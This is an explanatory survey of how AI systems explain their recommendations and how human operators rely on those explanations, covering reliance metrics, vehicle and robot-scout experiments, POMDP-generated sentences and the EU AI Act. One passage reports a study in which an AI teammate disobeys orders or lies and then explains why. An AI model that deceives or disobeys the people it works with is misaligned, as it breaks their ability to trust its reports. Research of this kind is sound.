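# Natural-language explanations of AI recommendations: how they are generated and how the people who decide use them

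## Recommendations, explanations and how their value is measured

Many AI systems recommend an action and leave the decision to a person. A natural-language explanation is a few sentences beside the recommendation that tell this person why the system made it or why it is right. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives two typical settings: doctors use systems that predict hospital readmission, and judges deciding on bail use systems that estimate the risk of reoffending.

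In a hypothetical case, a doctor is about to send a patient home after treatment for heart failure. A system estimates how likely she is to return within a month and recommends two more days on the ward. A short text below the recommendation reads, "This is her third admission since the spring, and her kidney values are still getting worse." The doctor reads it, looks at the chart, and decides whether to keep the patient or discharge her. The case has three parts: the recommendation (two more days), the explanation (the admissions and the kidney values) and the decision, which stays with the doctor. The same three parts are present when a robot scout advises a soldier to put on protective gear before entering a building. The operator is the person who receives the recommendation and is responsible for accepting or rejecting it, here the doctor or the soldier.

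AI recommendations are sometimes wrong. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) imagine a physician who would have diagnosed a cancer unaided but misses it after following incorrect AI advice. An explanation that made the advice more convincing would not help that physician. The value of an explanation therefore depends on whether people decide better with it than with the same recommendation alone.

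### A report or an argument

An explanation can describe how the system reached its recommendation or give reasons to think the recommendation is right. "The third admission since the spring raised the risk estimate more than anything else in the record" is a description of the first kind. Someone has to examine the system to check it, and it may be true even if the estimate is badly off. "Patients whose kidneys are getting worse at discharge often come back within weeks" is an argument for the recommendation. The doctor has to examine the patient to check it, and it may be true and useful to the doctor even if the system never used the kidney values.

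Researchers often use arguments in their experiments and call them explanations without comment. Bansal and colleagues gave participants questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from a language model called RoBERTa. They found no automated method that could write reasonable explanations, so one of them took a preparation book's explanations of the correct answers, shortened each to at most two sentences, and wrote supporting arguments in the same tone for the wrong options. Nobody examined RoBERTa's workings to write these texts, so they could not have described how it reached its answers.

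Even when the model that makes a recommendation also writes the explanation, the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had GPT-5.1 judge whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable and write a short rationale in the same call. They prompted the model to act as an experienced German car appraiser and restricted each rationale to the material the model had, which was photographs, specifications or both. Each rationale gave an appraiser's reasons for the verdict, which may or may not match the computation behind it.

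Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what produced the recommendation. Plausibility is the degree to which it convinces a reader, and verifiability is the degree to which it lets the reader check that the recommendation is right. An explanation can be high on one and low on the others. For example, a faithful statement that several hundred small weights added up to a risk of 0.71 gives a doctor nothing to check, while an argument unrelated to how the model works may point to the laboratory result that shows whether the recommendation is right. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also note that a correct prediction can come with an incorrect explanation, and an incorrect prediction with a correct one. The measures that follow concern the operator, and establishing faithfulness takes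 separate tests on the model.

### What the operator does with the advice

Agreement with correct advice is the share of correct recommendations that the operator follows. Overreliance is following a wrong recommendation. Error recovery is the share of wrong recommendations that the operator rejects and replaces with the right answer. In a yes-or-no task, an operator who rejects a wrong recommendation necessarily gives the right answer, so the rate of overreliance can be calculated from the rate of error recovery, and vice versa. This is not possible when there are more than two options. On an LSAT question with four possible answers, for example, a participant can reject the AI's wrong choice and still pick another wrong one.

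Appropriate reliance means following right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. A study that measures only one of these, or only how often people follow the AI overall, can't show how accurate the resulting decisions are. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if the AI is right in two thirds of cases and people follow it in two thirds of cases, joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3%, if all the recommendations they reject are right, to 100%, if all of them are wrong. Two common measures listed in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) have the same limit, because they measure how much the AI influences people but not whether that influence is good or bad. These are the switch fraction (how often people drop their first answer for the AI's) and the weight of advice (how far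 they move a numerical estimate towards the AI's).

Complementary performance is joint accuracy higher than either the person or the AI achieves alone. Some authors require less, such as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), who in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* use "complementarity" for any case in which the final decisions are better than the AI's would have been without human involvement. The stricter sense applies here.

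Questionnaires are easier to run than behavioural measures. Researchers ask participants how much they trusted the system, how useful the explanations were and how sure they felt. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected such ratings alongside behavioural measures. Ratings cannot replace those measures, because trust is an attitude and does not by itself determine reliance, which is an act. Schemmer and colleagues describe a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. A person can also trust an adviser in general and see that a particular piece of advice is mistaken.

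Even where higher trust changes behaviour, researchers cannot tell from a trust rating whether people followed more of the right recommendations or more of the wrong ones. In Bansal and colleagues' 2021 LSAT experiment, 63% of participants who saw one form of the expert-written explanations rated the AI's assistance as helpful, compared with 45% of those who saw only its answer and a confidence score. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

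### From behaviour to accuracy

Let p be the AI's accuracy, a the operator's agreement with correct advice and r the operator's error recovery. Then

joint accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·r

The formula follows from the definitions. If each case has one right answer, the final decision is right only when the operator follows a right recommendation, which happens in p·a of all cases, or corrects a wrong one, which happens in (1 − p)·r. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

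The formula matches published results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) also report an LSAT experiment using ChatGPT-5's answers to a set of questions, 60% of which it answered correctly. Participants who saw only the AI's answers agreed with 62.5% of the right ones and answered correctly on 27.5% of the questions the AI got wrong. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.60 × 0.625 + 0.40 × 0.275 = 0.485, and the paper reports 48.5% for that group.

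In an invented example, operators without explanations agree with correct advice 85% of the time and recover from 40% of the AI's errors (a = 0.85, r = 0.40). With explanations, they follow the advice more readily whether it is right or wrong, so a rises to 0.95 and r falls to 0.20. The direction of this change is realistic. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations raised reliance on inaccurate predictions as much as on accurate ones, and sometimes more.

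If the AI is right 80% of the time, joint accuracy is 0.80 × 0.85 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.76 without explanations and 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.80 with them. This four-point gain only brings the operators level with the AI alone. If the AI is right 60% of the time, explanations lower joint accuracy from 0.67 to 0.65.

| AI accuracy (p) | Joint accuracy without explanations | Joint accuracy with explanations | AI alone |
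|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| 0.67 (two thirds) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Explanations raise a by 0.10 and lower r by 0.20, so joint accuracy changes by 0.10p − 0.20(1 − p), which is zero at p = 2/3. Explanations therefore improve joint accuracy when p is above 2/3 and reduce it when p is below, even though the operators behave the same way in both cases. Two laboratories could run this experiment with identical participants and publish opposite conclusions about whether explanations improve decisions if one used an AI that is right 80% of the time and the other used an AI that is right 60% of the time.

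If an AI's accuracy is p, one point of agreement is worth p/(1 − p) points of error recovery. Mishra and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 75%, so on their task one extra point of agreement makes up for three lost points of error recovery. The more accurate the AI, the more easily an explanation can raise people's accuracy by making them compliant.

A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that operators have become better at telling good advice from bad. If the example is a yes-or-no task, operators without explanations follow 85% of right recommendations and 60% of wrong ones. With explanations they follow 95% and 80%, so the gap shrinks from 25 points to 15. At p = 0.80, their accuracy rises even though they are worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines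 reliance simply as the probability of following the recommendation, and separates losses from following too much or too little from losses from failing to tell cases apart.

Whether the explanation helps is also a separate question from whether the operator is worth having. An operator improves on the AI only when they correct more errors than they introduce, that is, when (1 − p)·r is larger than p·(1 − a). In the example, this holds up to an AI accuracy of about 0.73 without explanations and up to 0.80 with them. At p = 0.60 the explanations make the operators less accurate, yet the operators still beat the AI. At p = 0.90 the explanations add seven points, but the hospital would still get more cases right by carrying out every recommendation automatically. Real participants often do worse than the AI alone. Across all the groups in the used-car experiment, people rejected right advice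 in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which left them about 11 points below the AI.

The formula weighs all errors equally, though keeping a patient two needless days and sending a patient home too early do not cause equal harm. The table also holds a and r fixed while p varies, but with real operators they may change with p. Schoeffer and colleagues cite evidence that people quickly come to over-rely on highly accurate automation and under-rely on automation that often fails. The break-even of two thirds applies only to this example, and for any real system a and r must be measured at its actual accuracy.

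### Why the comparison group needs the recommendation

To measure what an explanation adds, an experiment needs a recommendation-only condition, in which participants see the recommendation without the explanation. Comparing participants who see both with unassisted people measures the combined effect of the recommendation and the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect of an AI's answer separately from that of its explanation in a small study with 27 participants. The participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, which was a text by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in one block of puzzles and a heat map over the image in the other. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. If the researchers had measured accuracy only at the start and the end, they would have found a gain of almost 12 points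 from "AI with explanations", although none of it came from the explanations. Participants' confidence barely changed after the answer but rose after the explanation, so judging the explanations by a questionnaire would also have been misleading.

The two groups should also see the same recommendations, since equally accurate sets can contain different errors. In a second puzzle experiment by the same team, the recommendation-only group saw a mixture of answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised puzzle-solving network, while participants who read text explanations saw only Claude's answers. Both sets were 60% correct, but one model's mistakes may be easier to spot than the other's, so error recovery could differ between the groups even if the explanations had no effect.

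Researchers must also choose whether participants answer on their own before seeing the advice. Schemmer and colleagues argue that they should. When someone agrees with correct advice, the advice may have changed their mind or merely matched what they already thought, and researchers can tell which only if they have a first answer. Schemmer and colleagues therefore exclude cases where the first answer matches the advice, and count how often people switch to correct advice and how often they keep their own answer when the advice is wrong. Of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 use a two-step procedure like this. Schoeffer and colleagues prefer to show the advice from the start, because people may anchor on their first answer and because many real decisions don't include that step.

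Random assignment removes much of the difficulty when the goal is only to value an explanation. Participants who would have been right without the advice are about equally common in both groups, so a difference in a or r between the groups still reflects the explanation, even though neither number alone measures how many participants changed their minds because of the advice.

Some experiments give the comparison group more than the bare recommendation. Bansal and colleagues added the AI's confidence score, arguing that most models can produce one and that it helps people decide. This makes the test harder, because an explanation that improves on the bare recommendation may still add nothing for an operator who can already see a confidence score of 62%.

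## What an operator needs to know about a decision

To judge a recommendation, an operator has to know what is going on and what is likely to happen next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this knowledge situation awareness. In 1995 the engineer Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the basic elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what will happen in the near future. A drone dispatcher reaches the first level when she reads that the wind over a ridge is 14 metres per second, the second when she recognises that her drone can't hold its course in wind above 12 metres per second, and the third when she expects it to drift off course on the far side of the ridge.

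Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, used this division to set out what a robot or planning program should show its supervisor. At level 1 of their model, the display shows the system's current state, its goal and the action it proposes. Level 2 covers the system's reasoning and the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the predicted outcome, the chance of success or failure, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

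Suppose a drone has to bring blood plasma to a clinic by 15:00. It can take a short route over a ridge or a longer one along a river, and the system recommends the river route.

| Level | Content | Text beside the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal and proposed action | "Take the river route, leaving now, to reach the clinic before 15:00." |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | "Wind over the ridge is 14 m/s and the drone's limit is 12. Wind along the river is 8, and the battery covers the extra distance." |
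| 3 | Projected outcome and uncertainty | "Expected arrival is 14:40, most likely between 14:30 and 14:55. The river wind reading is an hour old. Above 12 m/s the drone would have to turn back." |

Level 1 text contains little more than the recommendation and its goal, and the reasons begin at level 2. In Endsley's account, each level builds on the one below. Chen and colleagues instead treat their levels as separate kinds of information, so an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

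Uncertainty is hard to put into words. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise in probability from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, while the same rise expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold increase. They suggest giving ranges instead of single probabilities, as in the arrival time above. They also recommend that military displays give the chance of success rather than the chance of failure, because people take more risks when they see a choice in terms of losses. Either wording may influence the decision, so a designer can't avoid this problem altogether.

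Operators also need to know how well the system performs in general. Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, want explanations to cover performance in the present setting as well as overall. They give the example of a self-driving vehicle trained on plenty of highway data but little city data, whose average reliability would mislead a passenger in either place. More information should not always increase trust, and Chen and colleagues expect operators to trust a system less if a display shows that it is unreliable.

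### "Why this route and not that one?"

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Tim Miller reviewed what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to one another. One of his main conclusions is that why-questions are contrastive. Someone who asks why something happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Miller calls what happened the fact and the alternative the foil, which people often leave unsaid.

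A list of true reasons may not explain why one option is better than another. Telling a drone dispatcher that the river route has clear airspace and a safe landing site doesn't explain why she should avoid the ridge route if that route has both too. The explanation has to identify the alternative and include a difference between the two, in this case that the wind is above the drone's limit on the ridge route and below it on the river route. If the alternative has other advantages, the explanation must also include why they matter less.

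The arithmetic is simple for a system that scores each option by adding up weighted features. If feature i has weight w_i and value x_i, the system prefers option A to option B by

S(A) − S(B) = Σ w_i · (x_i(A) − x_i(B))

A feature that has the same value for both options does not affect the choice between them, however large its weight. Suppose the river route earns 40 points for airspace, 30 for its landing site, 20 for wind and 5 for speed, a total of 95. The ridge route earns 40, 30, 5 and 10 for the same features, a total of 85. An explanation that lists the river route's two largest contributions would mention airspace and the landing site, which did not affect the choice. The river route scores ten points higher because it gains 15 on wind and loses 5 on speed.

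The right answer also depends on which alternative the operator is thinking of. An operator who asks "Why not the ridge?" needs to know the wind speed, "Why not wait an hour?" the deadline, and "Why not send a van?" the state of the roads. Whoever writes a fixed explanation has to guess which question the operator will ask. Chen and colleagues describe a map display designed to answer one likely question, why the system did not send the nearest vehicle. Larger icons mark vehicles that can arrive sooner, and the opacity of each icon shows how well the vehicle suits the mission, so the operator can see that the nearest one lacks the right equipment.

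Miller also argued that people find causes more satisfying than probabilities as explanations. "The river route succeeds 90% of the time" is a poor explanation of why the system chose that route. The dispatcher still needs that figure, because she has to decide whether to send the drone at all.

### Experiments with unmanned vehicles

Researchers have tested these ideas mostly on people supervising unmanned vehicles in simulations. The researchers decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so the results do not depend on how capable AI models were at the time.

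In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado and colleagues, 2016), participants gave orders to a mixed group of vehicles. For every mission, a planning program offered a preferred plan and a second one. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. Performance, trust and rated usability rose as transparency increased, while workload and response time did not increase.

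The program's preferred plan was wrong in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Showing the program's reasoning seems well suited to such errors, since an operator who knows what the commander wants can see that the reasoning leaves it out. *Intelligent Agent Transparency: The Design and Evaluation of an Interface* (2016) reports a related evaluation of an interface built on the same model. Performance also improved, although usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty.

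Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft at the University of Western Australia used a different kind of error in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). They asked 131 students to choose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions, with at most 25 seconds per choice. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. Each mission weighted these three factors differently, and conditions such as rain on a route could change the scores. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

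For half of the missions, participants saw the recommendation with a basic display of how heavily the program weighted each factor. For the other half, they saw a fuller display, which marked the vehicle the program rated better on each factor and used bar charts to show how it had calculated the scores. The fuller display is close to a contrastive answer, and the foil is obvious because there are only two options. It also let participants check the advice. If the program had failed to account for rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not in the chart.

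The table shows the results for the 64 participants who saw no confidence rating. Because participants chose between only two vehicles, the rate of correct rejections equals error recovery. The last row shows the joint accuracy that the formula gives for the first two rows.

| Measure | Basic display | Fuller display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct advice | 85% | 91% |
| Error recovery | 72% | 73% |
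| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Joint accuracy (calculated) | 81.8% | 86.5% |

Nearly all of the gain comes from greater agreement with correct advice. The same participants had chosen the right vehicle in 84% of practice missions without any recommendation. The advice may therefore have added nothing to their own judgement when it came with the basic display, though they did slightly better with the fuller display than they had in practice. This comparison is rough, because the practice missions came first and there were only 20 of them.

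Tatasciore and colleagues also report a stronger bias towards agreeing with the program. In these results the bias did no visible damage. Participants accepted more of the right recommendations and about as many of the wrong ones as before, so they agreed more often overall and were also better at telling the two apart. The disappointing result is error recovery. The fuller display put the program's mistakes in plain view, and participants caught hardly any more of them. (The section "How people read, check or skip an explanation" takes up the reasons.)

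The other 67 participants also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, which they had learned meant a 90% or 60% chance of being right. Seeing these ratings did not improve their results overall. When the program was somewhat confident, they corrected 74% of its errors and agreed with 87% of its correct advice. When it was highly confident, the figures were 64% and 91%. With only two options, a recommendation with a 60% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than the alternative, so the lower rating could give participants a reason to check the advice, but not to reject it without checking.

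In two later experiments with an 80% reliable program, however, the group found that the fuller display did not significantly improve how well participants told right advice from wrong in either experiment (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025, *Adaptable Automation Transparency*). When they pooled these with four earlier experiments, the fuller display raised agreement with correct advice, sped up correct decisions and reduced perceived workload, but it did not improve error recovery. Participants in the new experiments could also choose when to see the fuller display, and they did so on only 41% of missions. That design belongs with "Ways of presenting explanations that help people catch errors".

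These comparisons are between less and more information about the system's reasoning. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) assigned 142 students to see only the program's recommendations, the recommendations with its final scores for each vehicle, or the recommendations with those scores and the calculations behind them. Each student completed one block of missions with recommendations, 82.5% of them right, and one without.

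When given recommendations, students who also had either form of additional information chose the right vehicle 91% of the time, about half a standard deviation better than those who saw the recommendation alone. Without recommendations, the information made no significant difference. The two effects did not differ significantly from each other, so these results don't show that the information helps only when it accompanies a recommendation.

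Across both blocks, correct decisions also took longer with the additional information (17.8 seconds) than without it (14.2 seconds). Students who saw the full calculations were faster (15.7 seconds) than those who saw only the final scores (19.9 seconds). This helps to reconcile the findings on speed, because a display gives people more to process, but a more complete one can save them from reconstructing the reasoning themselves. Gegoff and colleagues attribute the time saved to simple graphical symbols, and a paragraph of prose with the same content might take longer to read.

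Results from other tasks are broadly favourable. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, who found that transparency had a large benefit for accuracy and a medium one for speed, and also made people depend more on the automation. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* cites individual studies in which transparency had no benefit, or made decisions less accurate because people agreed too readily. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 professional ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Greater transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding to their workload.

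The systematic review *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) pooled 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024 and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This only partly supports the idea behind the transparency model, because an association does not show that raising awareness with an explanation will improve performance. The vehicle experiments also suggest that people can miss an error even when they have the information that exposes it.

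### Reading while the work goes on

In the vehicle experiments, the mission paused while the participant decided, but many operators have to decide while their work continues. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2021) studied people building a house in the video game Minecraft with an artificial teammate. A person who stopped to study an explanation of the teammate's behaviour had less attention for the building.

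A first experiment confirmed that explanations could improve situation awareness. In a second experiment, on team performance, novices benefited from knowing more about what their teammate was doing, though the extra mental effort could also hold them back. Experts performed worse with explanations than without them.

The likely reason is that experts had less to learn from an explanation but still had to pay attention to it. An explanation is worth reading only if it tells operators something they don't know that could change what they do. An experienced dispatcher might need to know only that the wind reading is an hour old, while a new one may also need to know the drone's wind limit. The teammate's explanations included a diagram of its decision rules, so a sentence or two of text may not hinder experts to the same degree.

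### When a teammate should explain itself

Miller noted that people ask for explanations mainly when something unexpected happens. If a system departs from an order, the obvious question is why it took that action instead of the one the operator ordered. The ordered action is the foil, the alternative against which the operator wants the system's action explained.

In *I know this looks bad, but I can explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) ran an online experiment in which 156 participants were given scenarios with a human or an AI teammate. They measured how the teammate's explanations affected trust and the perceived effectiveness of the team. Participants trusted an AI teammate more when it explained why it had disobeyed an order, but less when it explained why it had lied.

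A good reason for disobeying can show that the teammate was still pursuing the shared goal. An explanation for a lie confirms that the teammate deceived people on purpose, and they now have reason to doubt what it tells them. This doesn't mean that a system should hide a lie, since lower trust may be the right response. The experiment also measured people's attitudes toward the teammate, not how much they relied on it.

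### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some operators will be legally entitled to this kind of information. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in recruitment and credit scoring. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not cover an army's version of the vehicle planners above.

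Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations and, where applicable, give information that helps users interpret and explain its output. Article 14 requires that, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

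Neither article requires a written explanation with every recommendation. A provider might meet the requirements with charts, training or a good manual. The provisions on interpretation and automation bias can also conflict, since the fuller displays in the vehicle experiments made the reasoning easier to follow but also made people more willing to agree.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the first high-risk systems on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.

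## Explanations built from the system's own calculations

A system that calculates its recommendations already holds much of what an operator needs to know, such as the chance of danger or the penalty for a delay. A program can put these numbers into sentences, adding only the wording, and developers can check each sentence against the number it came from. A language model that writes a justification without a separate calculation behind it has to supply the content as well.

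### How a robot scout's calculation becomes text

A robot that scans buildings and tells a soldier whether to put on protective gear relies on sensors that sometimes fail. Engineers often model such problems as partially observable Markov decision processes, or POMDPs. The robot can't observe the building's true state, so it keeps a probability for each possible state. These probabilities together are called its belief, and the robot updates them after every sensor reading. It then chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

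In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) wrote sentence templates for the parts of a POMDP. The table applies their method to an invented case in which a robot scans a pharmacy.

| Part of the POMDP | Content in this case | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| States and beliefs | Whether there is a threat inside, and how probable that is | "I am 95% confident about this." |
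| Actions | Declare the pharmacy safe or dangerous | "I think the pharmacy is safe." |
| Transition probabilities | How likely each action is to lead to an injury | "Without gear, your chance of injury is 5%." |
| Observations | What the sensor reports | "My sensor has not detected a threat." |
| Observation probabilities | How often the sensor is right | "My sensor misses 20% of threats." |
| Rewards | The value of avoiding injury and saving time | "Protective gear would slow you down." |

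Programmers write the sentences in advance and leave gaps for the numbers. To fill the gap in the first sentence, the robot looks up the probability it has assigned to the building being safe. For the injury sentence, it multiplies the probability of each state by the chance of injury in that state and adds up the results. For rewards, it calculates the expected effects on safety and time separately, then picks one of two prepared sentences for each, depending on whether the effect is good or bad.

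The 95% in the table comes from Bayes' rule. Suppose that 20 of every 100 buildings contain a threat, and that the sensor detects 80% of threats and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe buildings. It will give a negative reading in 4 of the 20 dangerous buildings and in 72 of the 80 safe ones. After a negative reading, the chance of danger is therefore

P(danger | negative) = 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.72) ≈ 0.05

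If protective gear adds 40 seconds and an injury adds 100, going in without gear adds about 5 seconds on average, so the robot recommends going in without it.

The robot could report only its conclusion ("I think the pharmacy is safe"), add its confidence ("I am 95% confident about this"), or add the sensor's weakness ("My sensor misses 20% of threats"). It will be wrong in 4 of the 76 buildings with a negative reading. All three statements are the same for all 76 buildings, so none of them alone helps the soldier pick out those four. Knowing that the sensor misses threats can help him catch an error, but only if he has information of his own. If he hears a rifle being loaded inside, for example, he knows that the negative reading is weak evidence against a threat.

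A confidence statement is more useful when it varies from building to building. Suppose the robot also has a microphone that is as accurate as the sensor and makes its mistakes independently. If the sensor detects nothing but the microphone picks up a threatening conversation, the chance of danger rises to about 0.31. The expected time penalty for going in without gear is now 31 seconds, still less than 40, so the robot still declares the pharmacy safe, but with 69% confidence instead of 95%. The lower confidence gives the soldier a reason to be careful, and if the robot also reported both readings, he would know why its confidence had dropped.

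All these figures depend on the robot's model of its own sensors. If the sensor is broken and never detects anything, a negative reading carries no information and the chance of danger stays at 20%. The robot will still report 95% confidence because its model assumes the sensor works, so its explanation will accurately describe a mistaken belief.

### The robot scout experiments

Wang, Pynadath and Hill tested their templates in an online simulation. Each participant completed three missions with a robot scout, searching eight buildings per mission. Entering a dangerous building without protective gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start, but the gear took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so it sometimes called a dangerous building safe. Its recommendations were wrong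 about 17% of the time.

The robot gave either its recommendation alone or one of three explanations. The first reported readings from the chemical sensor and the camera, the second added the microphone, and the third gave only the robot's confidence. Wang and colleagues recruited 220 people and analysed data from 202. These are the averages for the robot with the faulty camera:

| Measure | No explanation | Two sensors | Three sensors | Confidence |
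|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 3.66 | 4.46 | 5.71 | 5.51 |
| Recommendations followed | 74.2% | 77.0% | 81.5% | 84.6% |
| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 91.9% |
| Successful missions | 52.2% | 43.0% | 93.7% | 97.0% |

Confidence statements and three-sensor reports both improved decisions, with no significant difference between them. The two-sensor report did not help. When it showed that the camera had found no gunmen, participants could not tell whether there were none or the camera had missed them. The third sensor, a microphone, gave them a second source of evidence about gunmen. People did not follow significantly more or fewer recommendations, so the improvement came mainly from following the right ones.

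With the robot that was always right, explanations made no significant difference. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, by Wang, Pynadath and Hill, participants followed 93.4% of that robot's recommendations without an explanation and 87.8% with confidence statements. The paper analyses 140 participants, and its averages for the shared conditions are almost identical to those above. The two papers appear to report largely the same data, so the second is not a replication.

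The size of the improvement is also somewhat uncertain. The researchers added the three-sensor and confidence groups in a second round, after the two-sensor report had failed, and compared them with people recruited earlier. All 18 people they excluded for incomplete data had been in groups that received explanations. If people who struggled with the text were more likely to drop out, the explanations would look more effective than they were.

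In the 2018 follow-up, *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues had every participant work both with and without explanations, which avoided the comparison between rounds. They recruited 61 people from a US military school. Each completed eight missions of 15 buildings and was told that the robot was new each time. The robot was wrong about three buildings per mission. An injury now carried a three-minute penalty instead of restarting the mission.

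In half of the missions, the robot stated its confidence. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the share of recommendations followed and the share of correct decisions, which is possible because there are two options and the robot is right 80% of the time.

| Measure | No explanation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Self-rated understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
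| Correctly named the faulty parts | 41% | 28% |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69.0% | 85.1% |
| Agreement with correct advice (calculated) | 86% | 90% |
| Error recovery (calculated) | about 0% | about 65% |

Without the confidence statement, participants accepted almost every wrong recommendation and did worse than the robot alone. With it, they caught about two thirds of the errors and did better than the robot. The study did not measure mission success.

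Participants felt they understood the robot better when it stated its confidence, but they were worse at naming the parts that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the confidence figure and stopped thinking about where the recommendation came from. A soldier deciding whether to wear gear may not need to know which sensor is broken, but a technician does.

The team also varied how the robot looked and whether it admitted mistakes and promised to learn from them. Participants trusted a dog-like robot less than a mechanical-looking one on the first mission, but the difference soon disappeared. Admitting mistakes had no significant overall effect.

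The large rise in trust probably came in part from better decisions. In *The Dynamics of Human-Agent Trust with POMDP-Generated Explanations*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues studied 105 people using the same kind of simulation. By the third mission, trust in the robot correlated more strongly with how many correct decisions people had made (0.54) than with how often they had followed its recommendations (0.28).

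A confidence score contains no reasons, and in the LSAT experiment by Bansal and colleagues the comparison group saw one too. If a confidence score is treated as the baseline, the 2018 study shows the value of that baseline but does not show whether reasons would add anything. The confidence statement in that study was also unusually informative, because the robot's confidence fell when its faulty sensor disagreed with the others, which was when it made mistakes. In the vehicle experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, confidence ratings did not improve results overall.

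### Correcting the operator's picture of the task

An operator who questions a plan often expected a different one. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, trace this to a difference between the operator's model of the task and the system's. Their method, model reconciliation, looks for the smallest correction to the operator's model that makes the system's plan the best one.

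Their example is a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, which has to move a block. It plans to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, drive to the new location and put the block down. The operator sees no reason to tuck in the arm because she doesn't know that the robot may topple if it drives with its arm out. Repeating the plan would not help her, but telling her "The robot can move only with its arm tucked in" would. If she knew this, she would choose the same plan.

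In symbols, let π* be the system's plan, M the operator's model after the correction, and C(π, M) the cost of plan π in that model. The explanation is complete if

C(π*, M) = min C(π, M), taken over all plans π

The search starts from the operator's model and tries corrections from the system's model, smallest sets first, until the condition holds. A simpler program could list every difference between the two models, but most might be irrelevant to the plan. If it listed only the differences that concern actions in the plan, it might leave out the fact that rules out the operator's alternative.

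The shortest explanation may stop working when the operator learns more. If she finds out that the robot must also crouch before driving, the plan will seem to lack a step unless she knows that tucking in the arm also lowers the body. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else she learns about the system's model.

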